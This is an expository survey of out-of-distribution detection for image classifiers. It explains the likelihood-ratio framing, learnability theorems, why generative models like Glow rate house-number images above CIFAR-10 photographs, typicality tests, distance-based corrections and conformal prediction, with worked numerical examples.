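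Once someone specifies the junk, the best possible test is a threshold on the likelihood ratio p₀(x)/p(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this test catches at least as much of that junk as any other test that wrongly rejects the same share of members. It needs no prior, and it also gives the highest possible AUROC. On the line, the test for evenly spread junk catches 88% of it while wrongly rejecting one member in 20,000. The same test catches no junk between 1 and 3, though a designer who expected junk there could choose a ratio to suit it.

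Experiments with existing detectors are consistent with this. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared several well-known detectors on 16 pairs of member and junk datasets and found none inherently better than the others. The best detector depended on the pair and could change when training data were scarce. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that out-of-distribution detection may be too broad a problem and that researchers should look for more specific structure to exploit.

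### When members alone are enough to learn from

If an algorithm could learn to detect junk from members alone, a designer might not need to specify p₀. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study when such learning is possible. They consider a collection of situations, each with a distribution of members and a distribution of junk. Detection is learnable for that collection if a single algorithm, trained only on labelled members, approaches the lowest error its family of classifiers allows as the training set grows. It must do so in every situation, at a rate that doesn't depend on the situation.

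Overlap between members and junk can make this impossible. In the extreme case where the two have the same distribution, accepting everything gives an error rate of α, the share of junk, and rejecting everything gives 1 − α. Each policy classifies one of the two groups perfectly, but if half the inputs are junk, no policy does better than 50% overall. The training data contain no junk, so the algorithm cannot estimate α from them and has no basis for choosing between the policies.

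Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on members + α × lowest error on junk

The condition must hold for every α, but in the example it fails at α = ½, where the left side is 50% and the right side is zero. A collection of all conceivable situations includes overlapping ones, so detection isn't learnable for it with any family of classifiers that can both accept and reject.

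Excluding overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, can accept infinitely many inputs, and contains, for each input, at least one classifier that rejects it. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification can be learned, but here it means that the classifiers are too simple to trace every possible border between members and everything else.

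For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, since there are 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible small ones, but this doesn't help in practice. Fang and colleagues show that, with one known class, the family must contain essentially every way of dividing the inputs into accepted and rejected. A network that flexible would need about 10⁷³⁹⁸ bits of adjustable weights, one bit for each possible image.

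Their more useful results restrict the situations further. If only a finite number of member distributions are possible, and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each member distribution, one classifier must come close to the lowest error both on the members and on every kind of junk that may accompany them. Fang and colleagues formalise far OOD as a fixed minimum distance between junk and members, and detection is also learnable there under suitable conditions. In near OOD the two may overlap, and they leave open when detection is feasible. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) obtain similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose a threshold.

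Fang and colleagues require a training set size that works for every situation in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also consider a weaker requirement in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The algorithm must eventually stop with an accurate classifier, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the situation and have no upper limit. They do not restrict the family of classifiers.

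| Assumption about members and junk | Learnable with enough examples? | Can one fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A fixed minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the members' region has a known maximum width |
| They never overlap, and one of them has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the members' region has a known maximum width |
| They never overlap, and the members' region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
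| The same, and the members also have a density | Yes | No, even if the members' region has a known maximum width |

The result in the first row is stronger than the earlier impossibility result because it holds even with unlimited examples and an unlimited choice of classifiers. Any finite sample of members leaves gaps between the examples, and junk could fill those gaps in infinitely many ways.

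For several of the positive rows, Garov and Chaudhuri use a very cautious learner. It lists every situation that could have produced the training examples and accepts an input only if it is junk in none of them. If members and junk are always more than τ apart, the learner accepts everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts junk, but it recognises a new member only if a training example is that close. In the worst case, where members fill a ball of radius 10τ in the 3,072 dimensions of a small photograph, the learner needs more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ examples. Real photographs occupy a far smaller part of the space, and Garov and Chaudhuri think such favourable properties of real data may explain why practical detectors do better than the theory suggests.

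A training set of members isn't enough to confirm that junk lies far from them, or even that it never overlaps with them. These guarantees therefore also depend on an assumption about junk, although a much weaker one than a complete p₀.

### Stand-ins for junk

Zhang and Wischik use the likelihood ratio to unify a range of existing detectors. They argue that because the real p₀ is unknown, each detector compares p(x) with a substitute, which they call an OOD proxy.

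| Basis of the detector | Stand-in for p₀(x) | What junk would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | A constant | Inputs spread evenly over the space |
| A collection of other images | A density learned from that collection | Pictures of other things |
| Altered copies of the members | A density learned from the copies | Familiar backgrounds without the object |
| A general-purpose image compressor | Proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the compressed size in bits | Images that are easy to compress |
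| A model limited to small patches of an image | The density under that model | Familiar textures in unfamiliar arrangements |
| The classifier's uncertainty about the label | Proportional to eᴴp(x), where H is the entropy of the posterior | Inputs like the members, but harder to classify |

Many researchers introduced their ratios as fixes for failed density thresholds. Zhang and Wischik object to that description because they consider the ratio the principled method.

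The last row of the table also explains why a rule based on uncertain posteriors accepted the input at 10. Entropy measures how evenly the posterior is divided among the classes. It is zero when one class is certain and ln 2 when two classes are equally likely. Zhang and Wischik say they know of no work on what this stand-in looks like, but it is easy to work out for two normal distributions. Because eᴴ lies between 1 and 2, the stand-in is almost a copy of p(x), with up to twice the weight near the midpoint at 0. Junk drawn from it would hardly ever land at 10, and neither would members.

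The framework is more useful for showing what a detector assumes about junk inputs than for testing those assumptions. Almost any positive score s(x) is a likelihood ratio if we define p₀ as proportional to p(x)/s(x), so fitting the framework is no evidence that a detector works. Its performance depends on whether the junk described by p₀ resembles the junk it will actually receive.

Zhang and Wischik also propose to define the meaningful content of each known class as the features that its members have and the stand-in lacks. The features that define a cat would then depend on the choice of stand-in. If the stand-in is static, any smooth patch of colour counts as evidence of a cat, but if it is photographs of dogs, only details such as the shape of the face would count.

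The researchers leave open how to choose a stand-in that separates members from many different kinds of junk. Collected images have worked better than altered members, and the researchers believe this is because those images resemble the junk in the tests or partly overlap with it. If they are right, a high benchmark score partly reflects how well the researchers anticipated the junk in that benchmark.

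## Why junk can score higher than real data

Rejecting low-density inputs works only if junk gets lower densities than members of the known classes. Nalisnick and colleagues found that several kinds of image generator reverse this order on standard image datasets. They trained Glow, a generator that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it to score SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. The house numbers got much higher densities than new CIFAR-10 photographs, and higher densities than even the training photographs.

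They reported the scores in bits per colour value, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher density. A compression program built on the model would need roughly this many bits to store each value.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
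| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random static | 15.773 |
| SVHN | SVHN, new images | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, new images | 1.262 |

The gap between 3.464 and 2.389 adds up to about 3,300 bits over all 3,072 values of an image, so a typical image of a house number had about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical photograph.

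Static needed almost twice the 8 bits per value of an uncompressed file, so a density threshold rejects this kind of junk, which fills nearly all of the input space. The threshold fails on images simpler than the training photographs, and plain grey got the highest density of all.

Nalisnick and colleagues also found this reversal on the same two pairs of collections with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. After training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Glow gave higher densities to house numbers than to faces. After training on ImageNet, it gave much higher densities to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result appeared throughout training and did not come from a few outliers. Averaging the densities of five separately trained models hardly changed it.

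But the reversal disappeared when they swapped the training and test collections. Glow trained on house numbers assigned lower densities to photographs, and Glow trained on digits assigned lower densities to clothing. An explanation has to account for this asymmetry too.

### Junk with less variation

Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible function f that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers z. Training pushes these lists to look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. By the change-of-variables formula, the log-density of an image is then

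log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how plausible the list is, and the second measures how much f stretches volume near the image. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first term but clearly higher on the second, so the stretching seemed to explain their higher total score. To test this, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that stretches volume by the same amount for every image. House numbers still scored higher than photographs.

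They then replaced the log-density with a quadratic approximation around a point x₀ and compared its average over junk, q, with its average over members, p*. If both have their mean at x₀, the constant and linear terms cancel, which leaves

E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ ½ tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p)]

Here ∇² log p is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the log-density curves. Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of junk and members, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. Near a peak the curvature is negative. If junk varies less than the members do, the covariance difference is negative too, so the product is positive and junk scores higher.

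The formula is exact when the members follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, whose log-density has a curvature of −1 in every direction. If the junk has the same mean but a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, it scores ½ × 0.75 × 3,072 = 1,152 nats higher on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits), even when the model of the members is perfect. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the members have the smaller variance, the curvature is −4 and the junk scores 4,608 nats lower on average. This matches the asymmetry in the experiments.

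For the constant-volume Glow, the formula reduces to a sum over the three colours. Each colour contributes the variance of the photographs minus that of the house numbers, multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the photographs (CIFAR-10) and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the house numbers (SVHN). The photographs have the larger variance in every colour, so the formula predicts higher scores for house numbers whatever the model has learned. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. When they reduced the variance of each collection by moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, the scores of both rose, as the formula predicts.

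They call the approximation crude, and the results for static suggest that it misses something large. If every pixel value is equally likely, static has a variance of about 85 for each colour. By the formula, static should then score below the photographs by at most about four times the margin by which the house numbers score above them. In the table, it scores below them by more than eleven times that margin. Those figures come from the ordinary Glow, which the simplified formula doesn't strictly cover, but the size of the gap points to another assumption, that pixels are independent. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually almost the same colour.

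### Neighbouring pixels

In a made-up example with two adjacent pixels, each pixel has a variance of 1 in every collection, so only the correlation between the two differs. In the members the correlation is 0.95, so the difference between the pixels varies very little, and a model that has learned this gives a low density to any pair that differs by much. Under a normal distribution fitted to the members, smoother junk with a correlation of 0.98 scores 0.29 nats higher on average than the members, while static, with no correlation, scores 9.3 nats lower. If the model used only the single-pixel variances, all three would have the same average score.

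*Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same mechanism in general terms. The directions in which the training data varies least can dominate the likelihood, so junk that lies closer to the peak in those directions can score higher than the training data. In images, the differences between neighbouring pixels are directions of this kind. Images of house numbers score well because they have large patches of even colour, where neighbouring pixels differ little.

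Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson developed this explanation in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise it in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), flows learn generic image features, which overpower those that distinguish one dataset from another. A flow trained on photographs mostly learns how pixels relate to their neighbours, and much the same relationships hold in images of house numbers.

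Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with layers that connect every value to every other. The new model fitted the images less well but detected junk better on the problem pairs.

Fine detail can also make a detector look much better than it is. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites a test by Heng and colleagues with CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA faces, which come in different sizes. When the smaller images were enlarged to match, a diffusion-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.999. When the larger ones were shrunk instead, it reached only 0.502. The detector had been responding to the blur that enlargement causes.

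### Simple images and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem start from an identity that holds for any model density p and any distribution of junk q:

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the junk, the average of −log q(x), which is high when the junk is varied and hard to predict. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p describes the junk and is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. A large divergence lowers the average score, but low entropy raises it, and the effect of low entropy can be larger.

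In the example with 3,072 dimensions, the members have an entropy of 4,359 nats and the narrower junk has 2,230, which gives the junk an advantage of 2,129 nats. The divergence reduces this advantage by 977 nats, to the 1,152 found earlier. With the roles swapped, the junk has the higher entropy, so both terms lower its score relative to the members.

Individual scores could still overlap a lot even if junk scores higher on average, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound. If a random piece of junk's score minus a random member's score has mean μ and variance σ², the junk scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the example, this bound is 99.88%, and the true probability is even closer to 1.

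They left measuring each term's contribution on real images to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but the figures of Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough estimate. A Glow trained on house numbers encodes them in 2.057 bits per value, and a Glow trained on photographs encodes photographs in 3.464. House numbers are thus simpler by about 1.41 bits per value. Encoding them with the photograph model instead of their own adds only 0.33 bits, so they still outscore the photographs by 1.08 bits. Each figure includes the error of the model that produced it, so the split is approximate. Still, the small increase fits the idea that most of what Glow learns from photographs applies to other images.

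The identity doesn't explain why the divergence is so small. If house numbers never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them a density of zero, making the divergence infinite and the average score minus infinity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and infer from the finite scores of real models that poor fit may be part of the problem.

### High density without samples

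In high dimensions, a model can normally give high densities to inputs it never seems to generate, as Glow does with house numbers. The standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, where the log-density is 1,536 nats above that of a typical sample. But more than 99.99% of samples lie between 52 and 59 units from the origin, and nobody will ever draw one close to it.

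Samples almost never fall near the origin, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume. A typical sample lies about 55.4 units from the origin. The ball with half that radius contains only one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the full ball's volume, and the density at the origin is only 10⁶⁶⁷ times that at a typical sample, which is not enough to compensate. Junk with a variance of 0.25 lies about 27.7 units from the origin, so it has a higher density than a typical sample.

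Nearly all samples fall in the typical set, which is usually defined as the set of points where −log p(x) is close to the entropy of the distribution. In the example, the entropy is 4,359 nats, but −log p(x) at the origin is only 2,823, so the origin is not in the set.

Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed judging inputs by whether they fall in the typical set. Zhang and colleagues use the term "typical set hypothesis" for the view that house numbers have a high density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10 but occupy so little volume that none appears in 60,000 photographs. If so, even a perfect model would score them highly, and the mistake would be using a density threshold.

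Zhang and colleagues object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin has a 75% chance of landing heads, typical sequences of 100 flips have about 75 heads. The sequence of 100 heads is not typical, but it is 3²⁵ (nearly a trillion) times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the 100 heads would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable, and 100 heads would then count as normal.

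Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a related objection using the normal distribution. The origin looks atypical if one measures distance from the origin, but typical if one measures the average of the coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every sample. The point whose coordinates are all 1 has exactly the distance and density expected of a typical sample, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high. The result of a typicality test therefore depends on which property one measures.

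### A flaw in the model or in the test

Zhang and colleagues instead blame estimation error, because they assume the true density of house numbers is zero. They use a small example to show that such an error can be very hard to notice. Suppose there are a million possible members, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible junk items that never occur. A model that moves just over 1% of the probability from the members to the junk gives each junk item a higher probability than any member. Its average score on members worsens by only 0.01 nats, and about 99% of what it generates is still correct. With 100 possible junk items, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank junk above members.

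For house numbers the error could be far smaller. Judging by the SVHN-trained Glow, there are roughly 2⁶³¹⁹ plausible house-number images. The CIFAR-10 model gives each a probability of about 2⁻⁷³³⁹, so together they get about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, or one part in 10³⁰⁷. That total is so small that the CIFAR-10 model doesn't generate house numbers and training doesn't correct their scores. Moving all of that probability to photographs would raise the photographs' scores by an amount too small for any computer to detect.

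Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training method makes such errors more likely. Maximum likelihood severely penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something in the training data, but hardly penalises it for spreading a little probability elsewhere, so training favours distributions that are too wide.

The typical set hypothesis has two awkward consequences. If house numbers can occur among the members, no detector can separate the two perfectly. A worse model of the members could also be a better detector. Researchers demonstrated the second consequence by treating an already trained Glow as the true distribution and training another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. With celebrity faces as junk, the true density reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the imperfect copy reached 0.98. Neither consequence disproves the hypothesis, because people can tell photographs from house numbers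 even if a few rare images could be either. But they make it less attractive as an account of what a detector should look for.

Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing the true density of house numbers under the distribution behind CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues call their own assumption, that it is zero, untestable. The evidence that people usually bring up doesn't settle the matter:

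- Detectors that also flag unusually high scores do better on these pairs. Typicality would explain this, but so would estimation error, because wrongly inflated scores also stand out from those of the members.
- Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to give junk images low densities, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. In the latter case the scores of members stayed high. This proves that the architecture can represent a better answer. But if house numbers account for one part in 10³⁰⁷ of the probability, removing them costs nothing even if they belong there.
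- One might expect the failure to disappear as models improve if error were the cause. A model could come very close to the true distribution, however, and still be wrong about such a small share of the probability.

An artificial dataset would give a clearer test. A program could draw scenes by known rules that exclude digits, so the true density of a house number would be exactly zero. If generators trained on those scenes still scored house numbers highly, estimation error would be the only possible cause. That would show how easily ordinary training produces the error, but it would not prove that the same thing happened with CIFAR-10.

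Estimation error is the more plausible explanation for house numbers, since they don't belong among photographs of animals and vehicles. But in near OOD, a photograph of an unknown breed of dog may closely resemble some of the members, so even a perfect density could rank junk above them. The explanations based on variance, entropy and local detail are compatible with either view, because they describe which images get the excess density. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that a smaller error is enough to inflate the scores of smooth images, because these occupy less volume than textured ones.

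### Newer generators and learned features

Diffusion models produce much better pictures than Glow, a model from 2018, but Li, Lu and colleagues found that they can fail in the same way. They used the Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, and scored each image by the model's error in predicting the noise added to it, which is closely related to a bound on the log-density. The score did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but it failed "catastrophically" on Describable Textures, a collection of patterns such as stripes. When the researchers added noise to the textures, the model often restored them accurately even though it hadn't trained on them, as one would expect if it had learned local detail that textures share with photographs.

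They also tested whether a better density model makes a better detector, using flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces. The models that fitted the faces worst were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, but beyond a certain point, improving the fit made detection worse.

Their one-dimensional example shows that this can happen even without high dimensions. Members follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and junk follows one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density of the members gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it treats values far below 0 as suspicious although junk hardly ever occurs there. A model centred far to the left describes the members terribly, but it reaches 0.92 because it ranks higher values as more suspicious throughout, which happens to match where the junk is.

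If local pixel detail causes the failure, one remedy is to model a trained classifier's features instead of the pixels. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on features from ResNet-18, a standard network, and computed their log-density. With CIFAR-10 as the real data and house numbers as the junk, the pair for which Glow scored the junk higher, the AUROC was 0.933.

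They compared it with a simple normal distribution fitted to the same features and with a nearest-neighbour method, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over several junk collections.

| Known classes and junk | Diffusion density | Simple normal distribution | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near OOD | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
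| CIFAR-10, far OOD | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100, near OOD | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100, far OOD | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200, near OOD | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200, far OOD | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

On the two smaller collections, the diffusion density comes close to the nearest-neighbour method and beats the simple distribution, so a more capable density model helps there. On ImageNet-200, which has larger photographs, the diffusion density is hardly better than guessing for near OOD, and the simple distribution does much better. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or not trained well enough for 200 classes.

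Poor training may be part of the reason junk can score higher than real data, but it can't be the whole explanation if deliberately worsening a model's fit makes it better at detecting junk. Li, Lu and colleagues found this with a model that did fit. They described ResNet-50's features for ImageNet images by a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class, with the spread estimated from the data. As they gradually replaced the estimated spread with one that was equal in all directions, the model fit the class members steadily worse and detected junk from unfamiliar ImageNet categories steadily better.

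Features can also leave out what a detector needs. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as junk. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A score based on distance from each class, measured relative to the spread of its features, had an AUROC of 0.537, and even a perfect density over those features could not have done much better. A model of the pixels has the information needed to tell cats from dogs, but gives far more weight to other details.

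What counts as junk also depends on how finely the known classes are divided. Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that accurately captures the breeds would rate every dog as a hundred times less likely than a cat, and so more suspicious, although both belong to the known classes. That accuracy is a disadvantage for someone who wants to detect other animals.

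In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues still described the likelihoods of deep generative models as "notoriously unreliable" for this purpose. They trained continuous flows, newer models related to Glow that transform images gradually, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. Plain likelihood did worse than a test that ignores density and looks for leftover structure in the list of numbers the flow produces. For a member, the list should look like pure noise. Junk leaves patterns in it, such as correlations between entries, and the normal density doesn't reflect these because it depends only on the list's distance from the origin.

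## Rejection rules built on densities

A score that works well for choosing between classes can work badly for checking whether an input belongs to one of them. A program chooses a class by comparing several scores for the same input, but it checks membership by comparing one score with a threshold that has to suit every input.

In *Distance Based Image Classification*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed that distance, which often stands in for a density, can be better at choosing between classes than at checking membership in one. They took photographs of ten kinds of object from the STL-10 collection and represented each by its ResNet-50 features. Giving each photograph the label of the nearest class average was right 94.5% of the time. When they used the same distances to check whether a photograph belonged to a particular class, the AUROC was 0.874. They call raw distance a "terrible"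 measure of membership. The word is strong for an AUROC of 0.874, but if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps 95% of members also accepts about half of non-members.

### Noise that differs between images

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to everything in an image that has nothing to do with its class, such as the background, the lighting and the pose. They treat all of this as noise added to the features. In a space with many dimensions, independent noise is nearly perpendicular to everything else, so it adds its own squared length to the squared distance from any class average μ:

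‖x − μ‖² ≈ ‖x* − μ‖² + ‖n‖²

Here x stands for the features of the image, x* for the features it would have without noise, and n for the noise. The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which average is nearest. But it varies from image to image, as in this made-up example:

| Photograph | Noise | Squared distance to cat average | To dog average | To common average | Cat minus common |
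|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cat | 10 | 110 | 150 | 120 | −10 |
| Cluttered cat | 60 | 160 | 200 | 170 | −10 |
| Plain dog | 10 | 150 | 110 | 120 | 30 |

Every photograph is nearest to the average of its own class. But the plain dog is closer to the cat average than the cluttered cat is, so any distance threshold that accepts the cluttered cat also accepts the dog.

The last column contains the correction. Lin and colleagues subtract the squared distance to m, the average of all the data:

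d(x) = ‖x − μ‖² − ‖x − m‖²

The noise appears in both terms, so it cancels. On STL-10 this raised the AUROC for membership from 0.874 to 0.992. Subtracting the distance to a random point instead gave 0.965. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.992 means that a threshold that accepts 95% of members also accepts about 4% of non-members.

The non-members in this test came from the other known classes, however, and the correction has a weakness with junk. Multiplying out the squares leaves

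d(x) = ‖μ‖² − ‖m‖² − 2x·(μ − m)

The correction cancels the squared length of x along with the noise, so each class has a flat boundary, like that of a linear SVM, and extends without limit behind it. For the two classes on a line, centred on −2 and 2, the corrected distance to the second class is 4 − 4x. A typical member at 2 gets −4 and the outlier at 10 gets −36, so the outlier looks like a better member. The theory behind the correction avoids this by assuming that, without noise, all inputs, including junk, would lie equally far from the common average.

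Lin and colleagues also tested their full method on the test photographs mixed with an equal number of random Flickr pictures, which served as junk. This method represents each class by 300 averages instead of one and combines the corrected distance with ratios of distances. They summarised precision over all thresholds in a single number, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The method scored 0.970 on STL-10, against 0.922 for an ordinary softmax layer and 0.978 for an SVM with curved boundaries. It scored higher than that SVM on two of four collections and lower on the other two.

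### Testing each class separately

The density of a class with more varied members is also spread more thinly, so a single threshold for all classes would reject too many of that class's members. The usual remedy is to set a threshold t_y for each class y and treat x as a possible member of y only if p(x|y) ≥ t_y.

Thresholds t_y based on training scores are too strict for new images, because networks fit their training images better. Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, fitted class densities to the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and set each threshold so that 1% of the correctly classified training images fell below it. The rule rejected 98.4% of the house-number images from SVHN, but it also rejected 4.1% of new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 1%.

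Conformal prediction, a method that Vovk and collaborators developed, solves this with members that the model hasn't trained on. For each class, it turns the density of an input into a p-value:

p-value for class y = (1 + number of held-out members of y with a density no higher than the input's) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of held-out members of that class. The classifier returns every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level α. Suppose there are three classes with 99 held-out members each, and α is 0.05. A photograph of a bus has a density under the cat model at least as high as that of exactly one held-out cat, so its p-value for "cat" is (1 + 1)/100, or 0.02.

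| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Horse | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Cat |
| Blurred pet | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Cat and dog |
| Bus | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | None |

No class passes the test for the bus, so the classifier returns an empty set, meaning "none of these". The blurred pet gets two labels, so the output distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, point out that conformal methods based on the posterior p(y|x) don't distinguish them. Such methods are most likely to return an empty set when all the classes are equally probable, even though several labels would be a better answer in that case.

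If a new member of a class comes from the same distribution as the 99 held-out members, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are ranked by density. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of landing in the lowest five and losing its true label. This guarantee holds for any sample size and however bad the density model is, although the method needs at least 19 held-out members of a class before it can reject that label at α = 0.05.

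For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover junk. A "density" that returned random numbers would still keep the true label of 95% of members, but each class would also accept 95% of the junk. Adding classes makes the problem worse, because junk needs to pass only one class's test to get a label. If a piece of junk had a 1% chance of passing each of 1,000 independent tests, it would get at least one label more than 99.99% of the time. Real tests are not independent, but more classes still give junk more chances to pass.

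Hechtlinger and colleagues tried the method on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They described each image by 2,048 features from a trained network and estimated a separate density for each category by placing a small bump over every training example and adding up the bumps. When they tested the classifier on 100 images of random noise, it returned the empty set for all 100, even with α at 0.01, where it accepts more than at higher levels.

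That is a good result, but the test was easy because static looks nothing like a photograph. Glow also gave static far lower densities than real images. The ordinary network that Hechtlinger and colleagues used for comparison gave the noise low probabilities too. Its top label was "kite", with an average probability of 8%, so a threshold on the maximum softmax probability would probably have worked as well.

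Structured images required much higher values of α. Hechtlinger and colleagues tested 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock at α = 0.5, and their classifier returned the empty set for all of them, whereas the ordinary network gave seven of them a label with a probability above 50%. Rejecting a photograph of a boxing match, which is not among the categories, required an α of at least 0.55. At these levels, the classifier omits the correct label for about half of the images that do belong to a category. With α at 0.5, a quarter of ImageNet's validation images got no label, and the average image got 2.7 labels.

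### Flagging densities that are too high

Conformal p-values can control the share of members wrongly rejected, whichever score is used. The harder task is to find a score that ranks non-members below members. Raw density fails at this because it scores simple images too high. Most of the corrections below date from 2019 to 2021 and were tested on older generators such as Glow and PixelCNN, so their results are dated, but researchers have since applied some of the ideas to diffusion models.

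The simplest correction is to reject unusually high densities as well as low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether a batch of M inputs falls in the model's typical set. They reject the batch if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

H is the model's entropy, which they estimate by averaging −log p over the training data. To set ε, they repeatedly draw batches of M images from a held-out set of members, calculate the left side for each batch, and choose the value that 99% of the batches stay below. The table shows the share of junk batches that the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of member batches.

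| Model and training data | Junk | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Batches help because averaging M scores shrinks their random variation by a factor of √M, while the difference between the average scores of junk and members stays the same. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 1.7 standard deviations apart. At a 1% false alarm rate, the test would flag 19% of single images. It would flag 43% of pairs and nearly all batches of ten, much like Glow's results with house numbers.

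A road-sign reader can't rely on batches, because its junk arrives one piece at a time among genuine signs. Kirichenko and colleagues object that assuming a batch contains either only members or only junk is unrealistic in most applications. In the example with the bell curves, one piece of junk in a batch of ten would barely move the average, so the test would flag about 2% of such batches, compared with 1% of clean ones. Even when it flagged a batch, the test wouldn't identify which image was junk.

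Larger batches don't help if junk and members have the same average density. After Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the average score of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to H than the average score of new faces, so no value of ε could reject the photographs and keep the faces. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and the similar CIFAR-100 as junk, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150.

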